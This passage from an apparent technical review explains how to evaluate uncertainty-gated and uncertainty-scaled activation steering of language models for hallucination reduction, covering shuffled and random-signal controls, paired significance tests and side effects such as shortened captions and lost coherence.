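A signal that passes the previous checks can still select errors that steering is less likely to correct. In *HACK*, steering corrected errors much more often on questions the model could answer than on questions it couldn't. Simhi and colleagues built a separate steering direction for each group, so the difference didn't come from using one group's direction on the other.

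Suppose steering corrects 17% of errors on questions the model can answer and 6% of errors on questions it can't. If four in five uncertain errors are on questions the model can't answer, steering corrects about 8% of the uncertain errors. If only half of the confident errors are on such questions, steering would correct about 12% of them. Among the errors, using uncertainty to decide when to steer would then select those that steering is less likely to correct.

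A researcher can test whether an uncertainty signal is useful before building a gate that uses it to control steering. The simplest test is to run static steering on every question, group the answers by how uncertain the model was without steering, and count how many answers steering corrected and spoiled in each group. A gate looks promising only if corrections outnumber spoiled answers by more in the uncertain groups than in the confident ones. The test should use the same steering vector that the gate will control.

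For uncertainty-scaled steering, the test has to be done token by token. On multiple-choice questions, the researcher can add a little steering strength at one token, run the model again, and record how much the correct answer's lead over the others changes. This estimates the slope B′ for that token. With 4,114 candidate answers and, say, ten tokens in each, the test would take about 41,000 runs, which is modest for a 7-billion-parameter model. The covariance between these slopes and the signal would show directly whether the signal is higher at tokens where added strength helps more.

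### Random and shuffled signals

Matched controls separate the value of the uncertainty signal from the effect of changing how much the method steers. The control for gating is a random gate, and the control for scaling is shuffled steering strengths.

Shuffling removes any link between strength and slope, so the shuffled version should lose about as much to curvature as the original but gain nothing from covariance. Suppose static steering gets 500 questions right, the shuffled version 490, and the original scaled version 497. Uneven steering then loses ten right answers and the signal recovers seven of them, which leaves the scaled version three below static steering.

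Such a result would be more useful than comparing 497 with 500, because it would suggest keeping the signal and reducing the variation. At half the variation, the formula predicts a gain of 3.5 from covariance and a loss of 2.5 from curvature, which would put the scaled version slightly ahead of static steering.

The shuffle has to match the claim being tested. Shuffling steering strengths within an answer tests whether the signal identifies the right tokens, while swapping average strengths between answers tests whether it identifies the right questions. During generation, the steered texts soon diverge, so strengths recorded in one run no longer correspond to the same words in another. A practical substitute is to replay the sequence of strengths from a different answer, which also preserves how strengths rise and fall from one token to the next.

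It also matters to repeat the shuffle several times, because a single random arrangement may perform well by chance. Shuffling the signal doesn't test the steering vector, so Ong and colleagues also steered along random directions. This changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the typical significant side effect of a real steering vector.

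### Paired tests

A paired test counts only the answers on which two methods differ. If the new method corrects b answers and spoils c, the simplest version computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z-score of at least 1.96 in either direction is conventionally significant. Obule found that the entropy-scaled rule, with the base strength at 0.4, had a net gain of seven questions over static steering. The number of changed answers is unknown, but if it was 41, with 24 corrected and 17 spoiled, z is 7/√41, or 1.1, and the gain could easily be chance. With 41 changed answers, the net gain would have to be at least 13 to be significant.

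Detecting a small improvement therefore takes a large test set. If a rule raises accuracy by one percentage point and changes 5% of the answers, a test would need about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, whereas TruthfulQA has only 817.

Researchers can learn more from the same questions by measuring how much each answer's score changes, as well as whether its rank changes. Ong and colleagues did something similar for behaviours. For each of 96 prompts, they fitted a line to the scores at five steering strengths, then tested whether the average slope differed from zero. This kind of test can detect a shift that is too small to change any single answer but is consistent across prompts.

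Testing many versions requires a further correction. Ong and colleagues tested thousands of pairs of behaviours and used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Picking the best rule on one set of questions and then testing only that rule on another set also works.

### Length, fluency and other side effects

A steering method can reduce errors simply by making the model say less. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing method, VTI, on image captions. VTI lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 48.8% to 40.7%, a relative drop of 17%. It also shortened the average caption from 98.7 to 80.3 words or tokens, because it made the model more likely to choose the end-of-text token at each step. The share of all object mentions that were invented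 fell less, by 10% in relative terms. Another method, Nullu, kept captions at nearly full length but shifted the model toward rarer words.

Steering can also change behaviours unintentionally. Ong and colleagues measured how steering toward each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in all, using a language model as judge. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect. Most of the variation lay along one dimension, from brief answers to elaborate ones.

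Some side effects depended on which of two behaviours was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't reliably predict their side effects, and it explained at most 23% of the variation.

Steering can severely damage the text itself. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers produced by prompting. *A Coin Flip Per Token* attributes such damage to hidden states that drift out of their normal range as edits accumulate. Its method limits the drift by restoring each steered state to its original length and capping how far the state can point along the steering vector. A fair comparison has to apply such safeguards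 to every method, as Eshraghi and colleagues did.

Their results also show why side effects need a matched control. Steering every token lowered a measure of variety in word pairs from 0.91 to 0.68. With 20% of tokens steered, it was 0.89 for the high-entropy gate and 0.88 for the random gate, so nearly all of the benefit came from steering fewer tokens. A gate with a useless signal can therefore have fewer side effects than constant steering, but a random gate, or possibly just a smaller α, would do the same without measuring uncertainty.
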